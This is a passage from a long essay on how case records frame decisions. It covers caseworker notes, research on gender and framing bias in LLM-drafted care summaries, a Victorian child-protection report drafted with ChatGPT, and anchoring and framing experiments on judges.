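Case notes in free prose avoid some of these problems, but the people who write them still choose what to include. In *Unpacking Invisible Work Practices, Constraints, and Latent Power Relationships in Child Welfare*, Saxena, Moon and colleagues (2022) analysed 9,719 case-note entries about 310 families at an agency in the American Midwest. Most of the notes came from a team that helps parents get their children back from foster care. Their readers include other staff, the parents' lawyers, the district attorney's office and the judge. Staff spend about half their time on documentation.

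The researchers used topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, and then read the passages behind each group. They found that caseworkers did a lot of work their job descriptions did not mention, such as keeping track of foster children's medication schedules and going to court with parents who found the hearings confusing. An earlier study led by Saxena, based on observing and interviewing staff at the same agency, did not find this work. Case notes can therefore preserve discretionary work that is otherwise invisible, if someone writes it down at length.

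Saxena and colleagues also scored the tone of each sentence with software developed for social media posts. About 87% were neutral, 10% positive and 4% negative. They took this as a sign that the notes were mostly descriptive. That seems right, but tone is little guide to which facts caseworkers chose to record. "Mother arrived twenty minutes late" contains no emotive word but still counts against the mother. A note that leaves out the bus strike that delayed her is as neutral in tone as one that includes it. The European Commission's draft exemption for "neutral summaries" of asylum interviews also does not account for omissions.

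The agency's guidelines for recording supervised visits have a heading for concerns and none for what went well, although a worker could put that under the quality of the interaction.

A further analysis measured power by looking at verbs. If a mother "refused" to speak to a caseworker, the software counted her as powerful and the caseworker as weak. By this measure, caseworkers had the least power in their dealings with everyone else, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that these caseworkers play a supporting role, and warn that the method can't detect the power built into the system. But the caseworkers wrote the notes, and their observations will reach the judge. A silent mother looks powerful partly because a caseworker chose the word "refused". Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that the notes do not contain families' own accounts, and *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems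 Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), a related study, warns that such notes may play down the surveillance and coercion that many families experience.

The sociologist Dorothy Smith's *K is mentally ill* (1978) shows how an account can lead its reader to a verdict. It analyses an interview in which a woman explains how she and her friends came to see another friend, K, as mentally ill. Near the beginning, the woman says she was the last of K's close friends to admit it. This tells the reader what the story is about, and her reluctance makes her credible. The examples come afterwards, such as K insisting on swimming thirty lengths on hot days at the pool while the woman had a quick dip and lay in the sun.

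Without the account's opening, K would come across as somebody who likes swimming. Smith uses the term "cutting-out" for the way the account presents each thing K does as fitting no ordinary rule, so that readers can't make sense of it. She points out that K's actions have to appear as anomalies and not as broken rules. Somebody who breaks a rule may just be rude or lazy, but when there seems to be no intelligible reason for what she does, illness starts to look like the explanation, and readers feel that they have worked it out for themselves.

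The order of two lines in a care record can also change how a reader interprets a detail. "She keeps her purse in the oven" suggests a symptom after "increasingly confused" and a precaution after "burgled in March". Smith's evidence is a close reading of one interview, so it shows how an account can shape interpretation in this way, but not how often case files do.

### What changes when a model writes the draft

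Forms and human authors were already framing cases before AI, so the comparison has to start from the files agencies actually had, some of which were terrible. A draft made from a recording of a home visit might well be fuller than a front-and-back record, and a manager might learn something about the child from it. Time pressure drove most of the shortcuts in the Integrated Children's System, and drafting tools are meant to save time.

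Files written by people can have a systematic slant too. With the front-and-back record, staff in five authorities skipped the same pages without being told to, because they had the same form and the same deadline. This somewhat weakens the contrast that critics of AI drafting make between a model's consistent habits and the varied quirks of human authors, which at least don't all point the same way.

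Those skipped pages at least let a manager see that nobody had written anything about the child's health or friendships, and ask about it. Wastell, White and Broadhurst describe managers who checked each assessment for such gaps. A language model given a ten-page template and a transcript will probably fill most of the boxes, which makes a visit that covered little harder to spot.

Social work academics raise a different objection, about the effect on the writer. Ferguson and Leedham argue in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 article for the Open University, that social workers work out their thinking by writing, and that choosing which points to emphasise is part of professional judgement. If so, a tool that writes the first draft takes over some of the thinking, even if the social worker corrects every error. In a study they cite, social workers estimated how much of their working time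 they spent writing, then kept daily logs. Only 40% estimated that they spent over 70% of their time writing, but the logs showed that more than 90% did.

That figure could mean that social workers do much of their thinking while writing, or that writing leaves them no time to think. The evidence that writing helps them think is mostly their own testimony and scholars' interpretation of it, not experiments comparing the decisions of people who did and didn't write their own notes. Some of the writing plainly involved no thought about what a child needed, as when workers pasted the same paragraph into three siblings' records.

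A small Scottish study gives some support to the view that AI could help social workers think through a case. Iriss, a charity that promotes the use of evidence in social services, describes three workshops in which 16 justice social workers assessed fictional offenders, tried out ChatGPT on one of the cases and discussed the results. Participants valued it as a "critical friend" that offered other viewpoints. One said that people who know a case well can become "too narrow in your view". Others thought a newer colleague might use it as a crutch. These are participants' impressions, and they were using the software to question their own view of a case, whereas with a summariser that runs straight after a visit, the social worker reads a view of the case before she has written down her own.

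Staff will no doubt work around the new tools as they did the old forms. Social workers who use AI note-takers only for transcripts have gone back to writing the notes themselves, which takes up some of the time saved. Others may paste in the draft unread. A manager could not easily tell from the file which had happened.

Bovens and Zouridis's argument needs some adjustment for drafting tools. In the agencies they described, discretion moved to a designer who wrote a rule, which an auditor could in principle read and object to. With drafting tools, council managers choose the headings and the supplier chooses the model, but probably nobody decided which facts the model tends to pick. When caseworkers wrote their own notes, a lawyer who noticed that a note left out the bus strike could ask the caseworker why, and she would have a reason, even if it was only that she was in a hurry. If the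 software left it out and she didn't notice, she has no reason to give.

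## How a summary frames a case without stating anything false

A caseworker who checks an AI draft mostly looks for sentences that are wrong. Newcastle also tells its social workers to correct omissions, but the draft doesn't show what has been left out.

Take the 81-year-old woman again. Suppose that the transcript of the social worker's visit and the letter from the hospital contain these facts between them:

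- She lives alone in her own house and has fallen three times since April. The last fall broke her wrist and kept her in hospital for nine days.
- She walks indoors with a frame and holds a rail on the stairs.
- She can't get into the bath without her daughter, who comes twice a week. On other days she washes at the sink.
- A neighbour brings her shopping every Friday.
- She has lost six kilos since the spring.
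- In September her daughter found a week's tablets still in their box.
- She says she is managing fine and doesn't want strangers in the house.
- As the social worker is leaving, she mentions that her daughter starts a full-time job in January and won't be able to keep coming.

A summary of this file can mislead in six ways. *Invention* adds a fact that isn't in the source, such as a stairlift. *Error* contradicts the source, for example by saying the daughter visits every day. Both produce false sentences that a careful reader can find, and such sentences appear in asylum summaries and social work notes.

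*Omission* leaves out something that matters, such as the tablets. *Order* changes what the reader sees first, so the note might open with "managing fine" and end with the falls. *Tone* is the choice between accurate descriptions, such as "a tumble in the kitchen" and "a serious fall". *Unsupported inference* adds a conclusion that the facts don't justify, such as "she is coping well at home".

A reader can check an invented fact by looking for it in the transcript, but an inference is an opinion about the facts, so checking it means making the judgement again. A reader may well question "coping well", for example, but no line in the transcript contradicts it, and the woman said something close to it herself.

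### Two accurate summaries

Here is one summary of the file:

> She is 81 and lives in her own house, where she says she is managing fine. She walks indoors with a frame and uses a rail on the stairs. Her daughter helps her bathe twice a week, she washes at the sink on other days, and a neighbour brings her shopping every Friday. She was recently in hospital after a fall. She does not want strangers in the house.

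And here is another:

> She is 81, lives alone and has fallen three times since April, most recently breaking her wrist and spending nine days in hospital. She has lost six kilos since the spring, and in September her daughter found a week's tablets untaken. She cannot get into the bath without her daughter, who comes twice a week but will have to stop when she starts a full-time job in January. She says she does not want strangers in the house.

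Every sentence in both summaries is accurate. A manager who read only the first might award no support, because a council does not have to meet needs that a carer already meets. The same manager might want someone to visit every morning after reading the second.

Most of the difference comes from omitting the daughter's new job. If the first summary included it, the argument for zero hours would fail, because that argument depended on her. The missing tablets and weight loss also matter, because a neighbour bringing shopping doesn't solve either problem. "Recently spent time in hospital" is true but leaves out a broken wrist and two earlier falls.

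The order of sentences also affects how a summary reads. If the hospital sentence came first in the first summary and nothing else changed, "she says she is managing fine" would start to sound like pride. Tone probably matters least in this pair of summaries. Experiments, most of them on judges, address whether a trained official would resist these effects.

The second summary is selective too, leaving out the neighbour, the washing at the sink and the woman's own view that she is managing. Any summary this short has to drop something, so at best "neutral" means that someone chose the omissions with the decision in mind.

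### The same file for a man and a woman

The example shows only that this can happen. To test whether a real model makes such choices in a consistent direction, a researcher needs files that should all receive the same summary. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in Large Language Models in long-term care*, created them by changing only the sex of the person in real care records.

Rickman began with records of 3,046 older people receiving care from one London authority. Social workers had written a pen portrait of each person's needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman kept portraits of 200 to 500 words and removed any that would stop making sense if the sex changed, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, then wrote a copy of each with the sex swapped. For example, a Mrs Smith who couldn't get about alone in her one-bedroom flat became a Mr Smith in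 the same flat. Rickman dropped pairs in which any sentence differed in word count from its counterpart, which left 617 pairs.

Llama 3, Google's Gemma, and two much older models, BART and T5, each summarised both versions of every portrait at six maximum lengths. This produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 male-female pairs.

Rickman used two programs to score how positive each summary sounded, then estimated the gap between summaries about men and women for each model with a mixed-effects regression, which gives every record its own baseline. Rickman used chi-squared tests to compare how often words about physical health, mental health and appearance came up. For individual words, Rickman compared each record with its gender-swapped copy using a Poisson regression, a method for counts. Rickman treated a word's use as different only if both this regression and a separate test on the totals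 showed a difference, after adjusting for the thousands of words compared.

Llama 3 showed no significant gap on any of these measures, and Gemma showed the most. The counts below are for Gemma, across 3,702 summaries each of women and men.

| Word or theme | Women | Men | Men's count ÷ women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 | 18 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 | 1.59 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 | 1.35 |
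| "require" | 1,498 | 1,845 | 1.23 |
| "needs" | 3,656 | 3,209 | 0.88 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 | 0.63 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 | 0.54 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 | 1.05 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 | 1.08 |

The word "text" is on the list because Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase like "The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs", where the man's began "Mr Smith has care needs". "Despite" came from sentences about women managing in spite of difficulties. In one pair of summaries, the 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's summary, drawn from the same facts, read "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid, while the woman's referred to "health complications".

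The models rarely invented diagnoses. Rickman searched every summary for 54 diagnoses and found only 18 cases, across all four models, where the diagnosis wasn't in the original. The gender gap came from summaries that left out women's conditions or described them vaguely.

Gemma used 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women, which is a modest difference. The ratios for single words are larger, but the words are rare. "Complex" appeared at most once in every 22 summaries of men, so most pairs didn't differ on it. The evidence for "disabled" is weaker still, because each record produced six summaries and 18 uses could come from three men. Gemma's summaries of women were more positive than those of men on both measures of tone, by 0.042 on one, where they averaged about 0.7, and by 0.007 on the other, where they averaged about 0.33. The two measures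 were only weakly correlated in general (0.09).

The word "needs" could also favour women, because Gemma used it more for them and councils allocate care by need. It would be odd to count every difference as a loss for women, even if the overall drift towards softer language is real. Both models showed the same pattern across about 400 synthetic case notes.

Rickman's study included no caseworkers and did not measure any decisions about care. Rickman thinks softer summaries could lead to women getting help later or getting less of it, and that meeting the person would correct some of the false impression, but probably not all. Both guesses are reasonable, but the study can't test them. It also tested none of the products that councils buy, and its portraits were at most 500 words, much shorter than the transcript of a home visit.

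### How often a summary changes the tone

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) asked how often a summary feels different from its source, whoever it is about. They gave four models 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN, and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics.

Their framing score depends on labels. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source text positive, neutral or negative, and then labelled its summary. The score is the share of summaries whose label changed:

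framing change = (1/n) × Σ I(source label ≠ summary label)

Here *n* is the number of texts, and I equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 when it isn't.

A primacy score measures whether a summary favours the start of the source. Alessa and colleagues cut each source into thirds and used a standard numerical measure of similarity in meaning to compare the summary with each third. Writing *b* for its similarity to the beginning and *m* for its similarity to the middle, the score is:

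primacy = (1/n) × Σ I(b > m + 0.05)

Averaged over the four models and both sets of texts, the framing label changed in 21.86% of cases, and 5.94% of summaries leaned towards the beginning of the source text. The rate of framing changes varied more between models on reviews, where three of them changed the label about 15% of the time and Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini did so 34.5% of the time. On interviews, all four models fell between 21.9% and 26.2%.

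Most of these changes were a single step into or out of neutral. In the interviews, the most common change was from a negative source to a neutral summary. Full reversals between positive and negative were rare, at under 1% for each model on interviews. The paper's example is a tablet review in which the customer likes the apps, wallpaper and weight but is returning the tablet because of its storage. The judge rated the review neutral and GPT-3.5-turbo's summary negative. The summary keeps the complaints and omits most of the praise, and nothing in it is false. Because the customer was returning the tablet, though, a negative summary isn't obviously worse than a neutral one.

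The judge, GPT-4o-mini, is a weak point. It matched customers' star ratings 92% of the time in a test on 500 reviews. If its mistakes on a review and on the summary were independent, it would label the two differently in about 15% of pairs even when the summary had changed nothing. Three of the models scored roughly that on reviews. The real share is probably lower, because a review and its summary tend to be confusing in the same places, and some of the apparent mistakes may come from customers whose stars don't match their words. Nobody tested the judge on interviews, where the scores were higher.

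The primacy score has a different problem, which is that the start of a text is sometimes the important part, as in a news interview that opens with the news. In home visits, the important part may come at the end. The woman in the example didn't mention her daughter's new job until she was at the door, and a summariser that favours the opening minutes would probably leave it out. The study has no data on conversations of that kind.

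A revised version, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), tested more models and reported higher averages, 26.42% for framing and 10.12% for primacy. It also added a test with human readers. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them, and 84% of those who read summaries said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the originals.

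This is the only one of these experiments that tested whether a summary's framing changes people's choices, and the effect was large. However, the researchers picked examples with extreme changes in framing, such as from negative to positive, which are rare. Shoppers reading one review also have much less to go on than a caseworker with a file. The result supports the claim that a badly slanted summary can sway people, but leaves open how ordinary summaries affect them.

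### Newer tests

Both studies used models that their makers have since replaced, some of them several times. GPT-3.5-turbo was already old in 2025.

*Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) uses the closest material to a home visit: 154 interviews, averaging about 3,500 words, in which Americans described the chapters of their lives. Three small open models summarised each interview. Three psychology researchers read eight of the interviews in full and judged the summaries against them.

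The researchers repeatedly found that summaries left out painful events or described them flatly. One woman had talked at length about being molested as a child, and the summary did not mention it. Summaries of another interview kept omitting a brother's death, and a father's murder appeared as a plain fact. The models also drew inferences. A Black interviewee described growing up with few good experiences of white people, and a summary turned this into "hatred for white people". A man had done well at school before family troubles and addiction, but a summary said his entire life had revolved around addiction.

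The summaries also tended to be uplifting, and their most common themes were resilience, family and personal growth. The prompt asked the models to focus on how people find meaning in life, which probably encouraged this. A council's template can do the same, because a model will usually write something under a heading like "strengths".

Subbiah and colleagues also found differences by race and sex, which varied by model. White men's stories, for instance, became more positive than other people's. The readers rated summaries of men as less faithful than summaries of women for all three models, which seems at odds with Rickman's finding that Gemma played down women's needs. The two findings aren't directly comparable, because the men and women in these interviews had lived different lives, whereas Rickman's differed only in sex. Still, it would be unwise to assume that all summarisers disadvantage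 the same group. The readers gave the same rating only 58% of the time, and Subbiah and colleagues accept that many of the measured shifts were small and that some models might be good enough to use.

The most recent result is more encouraging. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), a November audit of open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download), varied patients' names to signal different races and sexes and found no measurable gap in the treatment of pain. It also cites work that found no gap in the latest proprietary models. Its most likely explanation is that newer training has removed the most direct form of the bias, at least when the task is short and the answer is constrained. The audit does not extend this finding to longer notes or free text, and it notes that the same families of models still react to stigmatising language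 in triage.

Drafting assistance produces free text. None of these tests gave care records to the strongest current models, so Rickman's figures for Gemma are weak evidence of what a council's tool does in December 2026. They are better evidence that two models released in the same year can treat the same file differently, and that nobody would notice the difference without testing.

### The doll in the court report

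Tests of this kind show tendencies across many drafts. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024) examines a single draft that went wrong in a real case. It was published by OVIC, the privacy regulator of the Australian state of Victoria.

The case involved a young child whose parents faced charges for sexual offences, though not against the child. A child protection worker used ChatGPT while drafting a report that would help the Children's Court decide whether the child needed protection. The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes. A later passage counted the same doll as a strength because the parents had provided "age-appropriate toys". That passage also referred to "alleged misconduct".

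OVIC classed this as inaccurate personal information, and the picture of the parents was wrong. But much of it could have passed a sentence-by-sentence check. The parents had given the child a doll, and "alleged" was literally correct for something reported to the authorities. The damage came from the inference that the toy was a sign of good parenting, and from a tone that didn't fit the facts. The worst fact was also in the report, earlier on.

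The worker's manager reviewed the report and signed off on it. About a week later, on the day of a further hearing, a department lawyer noticed the strange language and thin risk assessment. The department withdrew the report and filed a new one. OVIC found that the faults hadn't changed any decision about the child.

No one knows what the worker asked ChatGPT to do, because the department couldn't see the prompts. These reports have a section for family strengths and protective factors. The worker may have asked for a paragraph for that section, and the model may have used the information it had, which would make the template partly responsible.

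The department then reviewed 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year and found signs of ChatGPT in 100 of them. The signs included overly positive wording, such as a mother's "unwavering dedication" to her child's wellbeing. None of the other cases affected the assessment of risk as badly. The reviewers often couldn't tell whether a bad passage came from the software or from the unit's generally poor practice, and sometimes disagreed with one another, so the 100 cases are only suspected uses of ChatGPT. OVIC was confident that the software wrote the doll passage, reasoning that no human practitioner could reasonably have written it, but most of the other documents couldn't be attributed so clearly.

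OVIC ordered the department to block ChatGPT and similar tools for child protection staff until November 2026. Its newer guidance, *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026), advises agencies not to use public tools for assessments or decisions about people. In one of its invented scenarios, a teacher dislikes the tone of an AI-written email about a pupil and generates it again. The new version has a different tone but also gives a different opinion of the pupil, a change the teacher did not intend and may not have noticed.

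### People frame cases too

This would matter little if AI drafts merely replaced human notes with the same faults. Social workers also leave things out, soften them and put them in a persuasive order. Every description in Rickman's study already reflected what a social worker chose to record from a visit. If social workers had played down women's pain, both the male and the female versions would have carried that slant, and the test would have missed it. Rickman also cites research in which language models summarised health records better than people did.

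A common concern about AI summaries is that they repeat the same tendencies across cases. Caseworkers' habits differ, but a council that gives them all the same tool introduces the same tendency into all their summaries. The barring service's triage team, for instance, is to use one summariser for every referral. If that summariser tends to omit facts that appear late in a document, it will do so month after month, with no other author's habits to offset the omissions.

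This is a good argument about groups but a weaker one about individuals. Social workers' varied quirks may cancel out across a whole council, but that doesn't help the woman whose own social worker is careless. She would be better off with a tool that had a small, steady bias than with a social worker who might miss anything. But because the tool repeats its bias, a slight tilt against one kind of claimant, too small to notice in any one file, can add up to many lost hours of care across a city.

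Repetition also makes the tilt measurable. Rickman could run the equivalent test on a model thousands of times on a consumer graphics card, whereas nobody can send a social worker back to write up the same visit as if the woman had been a man. Going by that study, a council could have removed the measured gap by choosing Llama 3 over Gemma, which is much easier than retraining several hundred people. The November pain audit advises anyone repeating the exercise to use several names for each group and to report how much a model's answers vary by chance, so that readers can tell a real gap from noise.

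Framing problems are harder to correct when no better model is available. Alessa and colleagues tried 18 fixes and found that fixing one problem often made another worse. When the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 summarised product reviews, discouraging negative words cut framing changes from 14.5% to 13.6% but raised the primacy score from 7.0% to 18.4%. Telling the model to be an unbiased summariser, an instruction a council might add to its template, raised the primacy score to 22.9% and didn't reduce framing changes.

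Tests that swap names or sexes also miss omissions that affect everyone equally. A model that leaves out what people say at the door would treat Mr and Mrs Smith identically and pass. Rickman's test found no sex gap in Llama 3, but Subbiah's readers found that two later Llama models left out deaths and abuse. Finding such omissions requires someone who has read the whole source, and three researchers managed only eight interviews. An agency could pay for a similar sample check, but it would have to repeat the check whenever the supplier changed the model.

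## Anchoring and framing in judges and other adjudicators

Law schools and courts train judges to ignore anything that shouldn't affect a case, so studying judges is a demanding test of the claim that how a case is presented affects officials' decisions. Judges are also easier to gather than caseworkers. In *Gains, Losses, and Judges*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2018) describe the method behind much of the American research. At a judges' training conference, in a session with a vague title such as "judicial decisionmaking", they hand out a few short written cases. Each judge gets one of two versions at random. Nearly everyone in the room takes part, so the results don't come only from judges who are curious about psychology.

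### Measuring the pull of a number

Suppose two groups of judges read the same theft case. One group learns that the prosecutor wants 4 months in prison, and the other that the prosecutor wants 12. The first group's median sentence, the middle one when all the sentences are in order, is 6 months. The second group's is 8. The anchoring index is the gap between the medians divided by the gap between the anchors:

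anchoring index = (8 − 6) / (12 − 4) = 0.25

An anchoring index of 0 means the prosecutor's demand made no difference to the sentence, and an index of 1 means the sentence changed by as much as the demand did. At 0.25, each extra month the prosecutor asks for adds about a week to the sentence.

Many experiments have only one anchor and a control group that sees no number. For those studies, a version of the index divides how far the answer moved by the distance between the control group's answer and the anchor. If an official would have given the 81-year-old woman fourteen hours of care but settles on eleven after reading a draft plan of ten, the answer has moved three hours out of a possible four, and the index is 0.75.

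A high anchoring index doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Moving towards a prosecutor's request is sensible if the prosecutor knows the case well, and so is moving towards a draft plan if the plan is good. To show an error, researchers need to use a number that is irrelevant to the case.

### Numbers that should not have mattered

*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) reports three experiments in which legal professionals in Germany chose a criminal sentence after receiving a suggested one. In the first, the suggestion came from an irrelevant source. In the second, the researchers said they had picked the prosecutor's demand at random. In the third, participants threw dice to produce the demand, said whether the right sentence was higher or lower than the total, and then chose a sentence. In all three, participants' sentences moved towards the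 suggested number, and expertise did not reduce the effect.

The dice experiment is the cleanest of the three, but the dice may have seemed strange to judges. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), in *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?*, suspect that this made some participants take the experiment less seriously. Their own experiments look more like ordinary legal work.

*Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) reports one experiment in which American federal magistrate judges set damages for a plaintiff badly injured by a delivery truck. Half of the judges first had to rule on a motion to dismiss the case on the ground that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. The motion was hopeless, and almost all of them rejected it. They then awarded an average of $882,000, while the judges who never saw the motion awarded an average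 of $1,249,000. The second form of the index gives 0.31, using averages because the published account has no medians.

Applying 0.31 to the care example would reduce the manager's fourteen hours to about twelve and three quarters, a modest cut that the woman might still notice every morning.

Another experiment tested administrative law judges, whose work is closer to a caseworker's because they decide disputes inside government agencies. Their case concerned a woman whose supervisor had abused her with racial slurs and fired her when she complained. In one version, she mentioned a television court show in which a similar plaintiff won damages. In the other, she also gave the amount, $415,300. The median award was $6,250 without the figure and $50,000 with it. The index is only 0.11 because the judges stayed far below the anchor, but the median award was eight times as large, so a small index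 can accompany a very large effect on the person.

Judges also used numbers they were legally required to ignore. Some learned what a plaintiff had demanded in settlement talks, which the rules of evidence barred them from considering. A low demand of $175,000 led to lower awards and a demand of $10 million to higher ones, although the materials restated the rule. Bankruptcy judges setting a new interest rate on a trucker's loan chose a higher rate if they knew the original one was 21%, even though the researchers had just reminded them that the Supreme Court considered the original rate irrelevant.

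The experiment most relevant to a council's template had no anchor. Rachlinski and colleagues asked 131 judges to sentence a man who had stabbed a stranger in a bar after the stranger claimed to have slept with his fiancée. Half the answer sheets had a blank for years and the other half had a blank for months. Judges who answered in years gave an average of 9.7 years, while those who answered in months gave an average of 5.5 years. Fewer than a quarter of the judges who answered in months gave nine years or more.

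Judges probably get used to the unit their court sentences in, so Rachlinski and colleagues don't conclude that courts sentencing in months are more lenient. Care hours can also be expressed in different units. Fourteen hours a week equals two hours a day or four half-hour visits a day, but one of these may sound more generous to a manager than the others. A council that changed the unit on its form might shift some awards until its staff got used to the new one.

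### The pooled evidence

*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants, of whom 2,177 had legal training. It used Cohen's *d* rather than the anchoring index, which few of the studies would have reported in a comparable way. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the usual spread of answers within a group. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.58 means that the typical person who saw a high number chose a higher figure than about 72% of people who saw none.

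| Studies or subgroup | Number against no number (*d*) | High number against low number (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Lay people | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Written case under 1,000 words | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Longer written case | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Irrelevant number | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Number from one of the parties | 0.57 | 1.08 |

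Professionals showed slightly less anchoring than lay people in both kinds of study, but neither difference was statistically significant. Bystranowski and colleagues counted law students as professionals, which may have made the comparison less clear, although there were only 244 of them. On this evidence, legal expertise gives some protection against anchoring at best.

Publication bias arises when journals print striking results and weaker ones go unpublished. Bystranowski and colleagues used a statistical method to estimate how many weak results were missing. It suggested 14 for each type of study, and adding them cut the effects by about a third. The true size of the effects is still uncertain. The method works badly when studies differ a lot from one another, as these do. Also, among studies that compared giving a number with giving none, the ten unpublished results showed a larger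 average effect than the published ones.

Some effects shrank when tested again. The television experiment, with 82 judges, had a *d* of 0.69. When Rachlinski and colleagues later tested the same idea on new judges, the effect was 0.33 for a low award and 0.14 for a high one, and the high-award effect could easily be chance. The dice experiments had between 39 and 52 participants each, too few to estimate an effect precisely. Bystranowski and colleagues include a set of experiments with experienced international arbitrators, in which effects ranged from almost nothing (0.03) to 1.75.

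There is good evidence for anchoring in general. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger review of the whole field, combined 2,601 results and found a large average effect, even after correcting for publication bias. But it found weaker effects, or none, for incidental numbers, which people see without having to compare them with their own answer.

That exception helps show which numbers in a case file are likely to influence a decision. If a memo mentions that the neighbour lives ten minutes away, the ten probably has little effect on the care hours. A draft plan of ten hours is more likely to affect them, because the manager has to approve or change it, and so has to consider whether ten is too many or too few, as the participants with the dice did.

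Courtroom evidence is thinner and more mixed. Rachlinski and colleagues cite research on judges in Taiwan who relied heavily on the amounts litigants suggested when setting compensation for the unlawful use of land. They also cite an analysis of videotaped deliberations by real American juries, which concluded that researchers had overstated the danger from lawyers' demands. Real jurors seemed more sceptical of a plaintiff's figure than mock jurors had been.

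### Gains and losses

Other experiments tested framing by changing the wording of a case or its point of comparison.

In a 2001 study, Guthrie and colleagues tested framing by asking judges to advise a party in a copyright dispute over $200,000. Each side had an even chance of winning at trial and would pay $50,000 in legal costs. In one version, the plaintiff had been offered $60,000 to settle and would receive $50,000 on average from a trial. In the other, the defendant could settle for $140,000 and would lose $150,000 on average at trial. Settling was worth $10,000 more than a trial in both versions, but the judges were more inclined to recommend settling to the plaintiff, who stood to gain money, than to the defendant, who stood to lose money. The effect was smaller than in studies of other people.

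In a later experiment, 38 administrative law judges in New York City considered whether a landlord's payment system was fair. When tenants paid a $50 surcharge for using a credit card, 47% of the judges called the system unfair, compared with 5% when tenants got a $50 discount for paying cash.

Rachlinski and Wistrich tested whether the effect held when judges had to apply law, in eight more experiments with 1,186 judges in total. In the first, a company had promised a consultant a "fair salary" after his first year. Of 40 California judges, half read that the company cut his pay by 7% when there was no inflation, and the other half read that it raised his pay by 5% when inflation was 12%. Nine of the 20 judges who read about the pay cut ruled for the consultant, and none of the 20 who read about the raise did.

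Rachlinski and Wistrich treat the two versions as equal, but a 5% rise with 12% inflation is a real loss of 6.25%, slightly less than the 7% cut in the other version. That difference is too small to explain nine rulings in one version and none in the other. They raise a better objection themselves, which is that some judges may have compared the salary with the low national inflation rate at the time instead of the rate in the story. The experiment was also small, with twenty judges for each version.

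The second experiment was larger but had a weaker result. A flooring contractor broke a $12,000 contract, either to avoid losing $1,000 on it or to take another job that paid $1,000 more. Judges awarded the customer an average of $8,000 in the first case and $10,400 in the second, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Contract law gives no reason to treat the two cases differently, except that it excuses some people who face extreme and unexpected losses. The first case may have reminded judges of that rule.

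The same kind of choice arises in files about care. If the woman already had fourteen hours, a memo could describe a new plan of ten as "a reduction of four hours" or as "ten hours of continued support". On the evidence from judges, the first wording is more likely to make a manager hesitate. Wording that makes cuts feel like losses would protect people who already have care but do nothing for new applicants with the same needs.

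### Sympathetic defendants

Two experiments with unusually realistic materials tested whether judges favour people they feel sorry for. The researchers changed some facts about the person, so the experiments don't exactly fit the definition of framing. But those facts had no legal weight, and a summary can include or omit such facts, so the experiments show what that choice might do.

In an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn published in 2016, thirty-one American federal judges heard an appeal based on a real case from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. They had briefs from both sides, the statute, an earlier decision and a trial judgment of about 164,000 words. Half read about a defendant who deeply regretted the violence and went on to help lead a reconciliation commission, and the others about one who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. Spamann and Klöhn also varied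 whether the earlier decision supported the conviction. Posner and Saran describe the experiment in detail in *Judge AI* (2026) because they repeated it with a language model in the judge's place.

The earlier decision had no significant effect on the judges, but the defendant's character did. When the earlier decision supported conviction, all the judges with the unrepentant defendant upheld the conviction, compared with 40% of those with the remorseful one. Each figure is based on only a handful of judges. No judge mentioned sympathy in the written reasons, which relied on ordinary legal argument.

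Posner and Saran point out that remorse may have had some relevance, because a judge could take it as a hint that the defendant never intended to help the killers. Oddly, judges in the study were also more likely to uphold the sympathetic defendant's conviction when the earlier decision pointed towards reversing it. With so few judges, that may well be noise.

Klerman and Spamann (2024) gave 61 federal judges a more routine case, which Posner and Saran (2026) describe in *Silicon Formalism*. A woman was hurt in a car that her friend was driving, and the judges had 50 minutes to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas capped her damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, while Nebraska allowed the full $750,000. The researchers made one of the two friends more likeable, for instance a paramedic instead of a drug dealer, or someone who cared for a sick aunt. Sympathy made no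 difference to the judges' decisions. They chose the legally correct state 52% of the time, about the same as chance.

The second experiment had twice as many judges, so it deserves somewhat more weight on the question of sympathy. Both results could be right, though. The sympathetic defendant in the first was facing prison for mass killings, and his regret was at least related to the charge, whereas a driver's job has nothing to do with which state's law applies. The 52% is still not very reassuring, because if neither sympathy nor the legal rule drove the decisions, something else did. Half of the judges also had a loose standard to apply, which gave them more room to choose.

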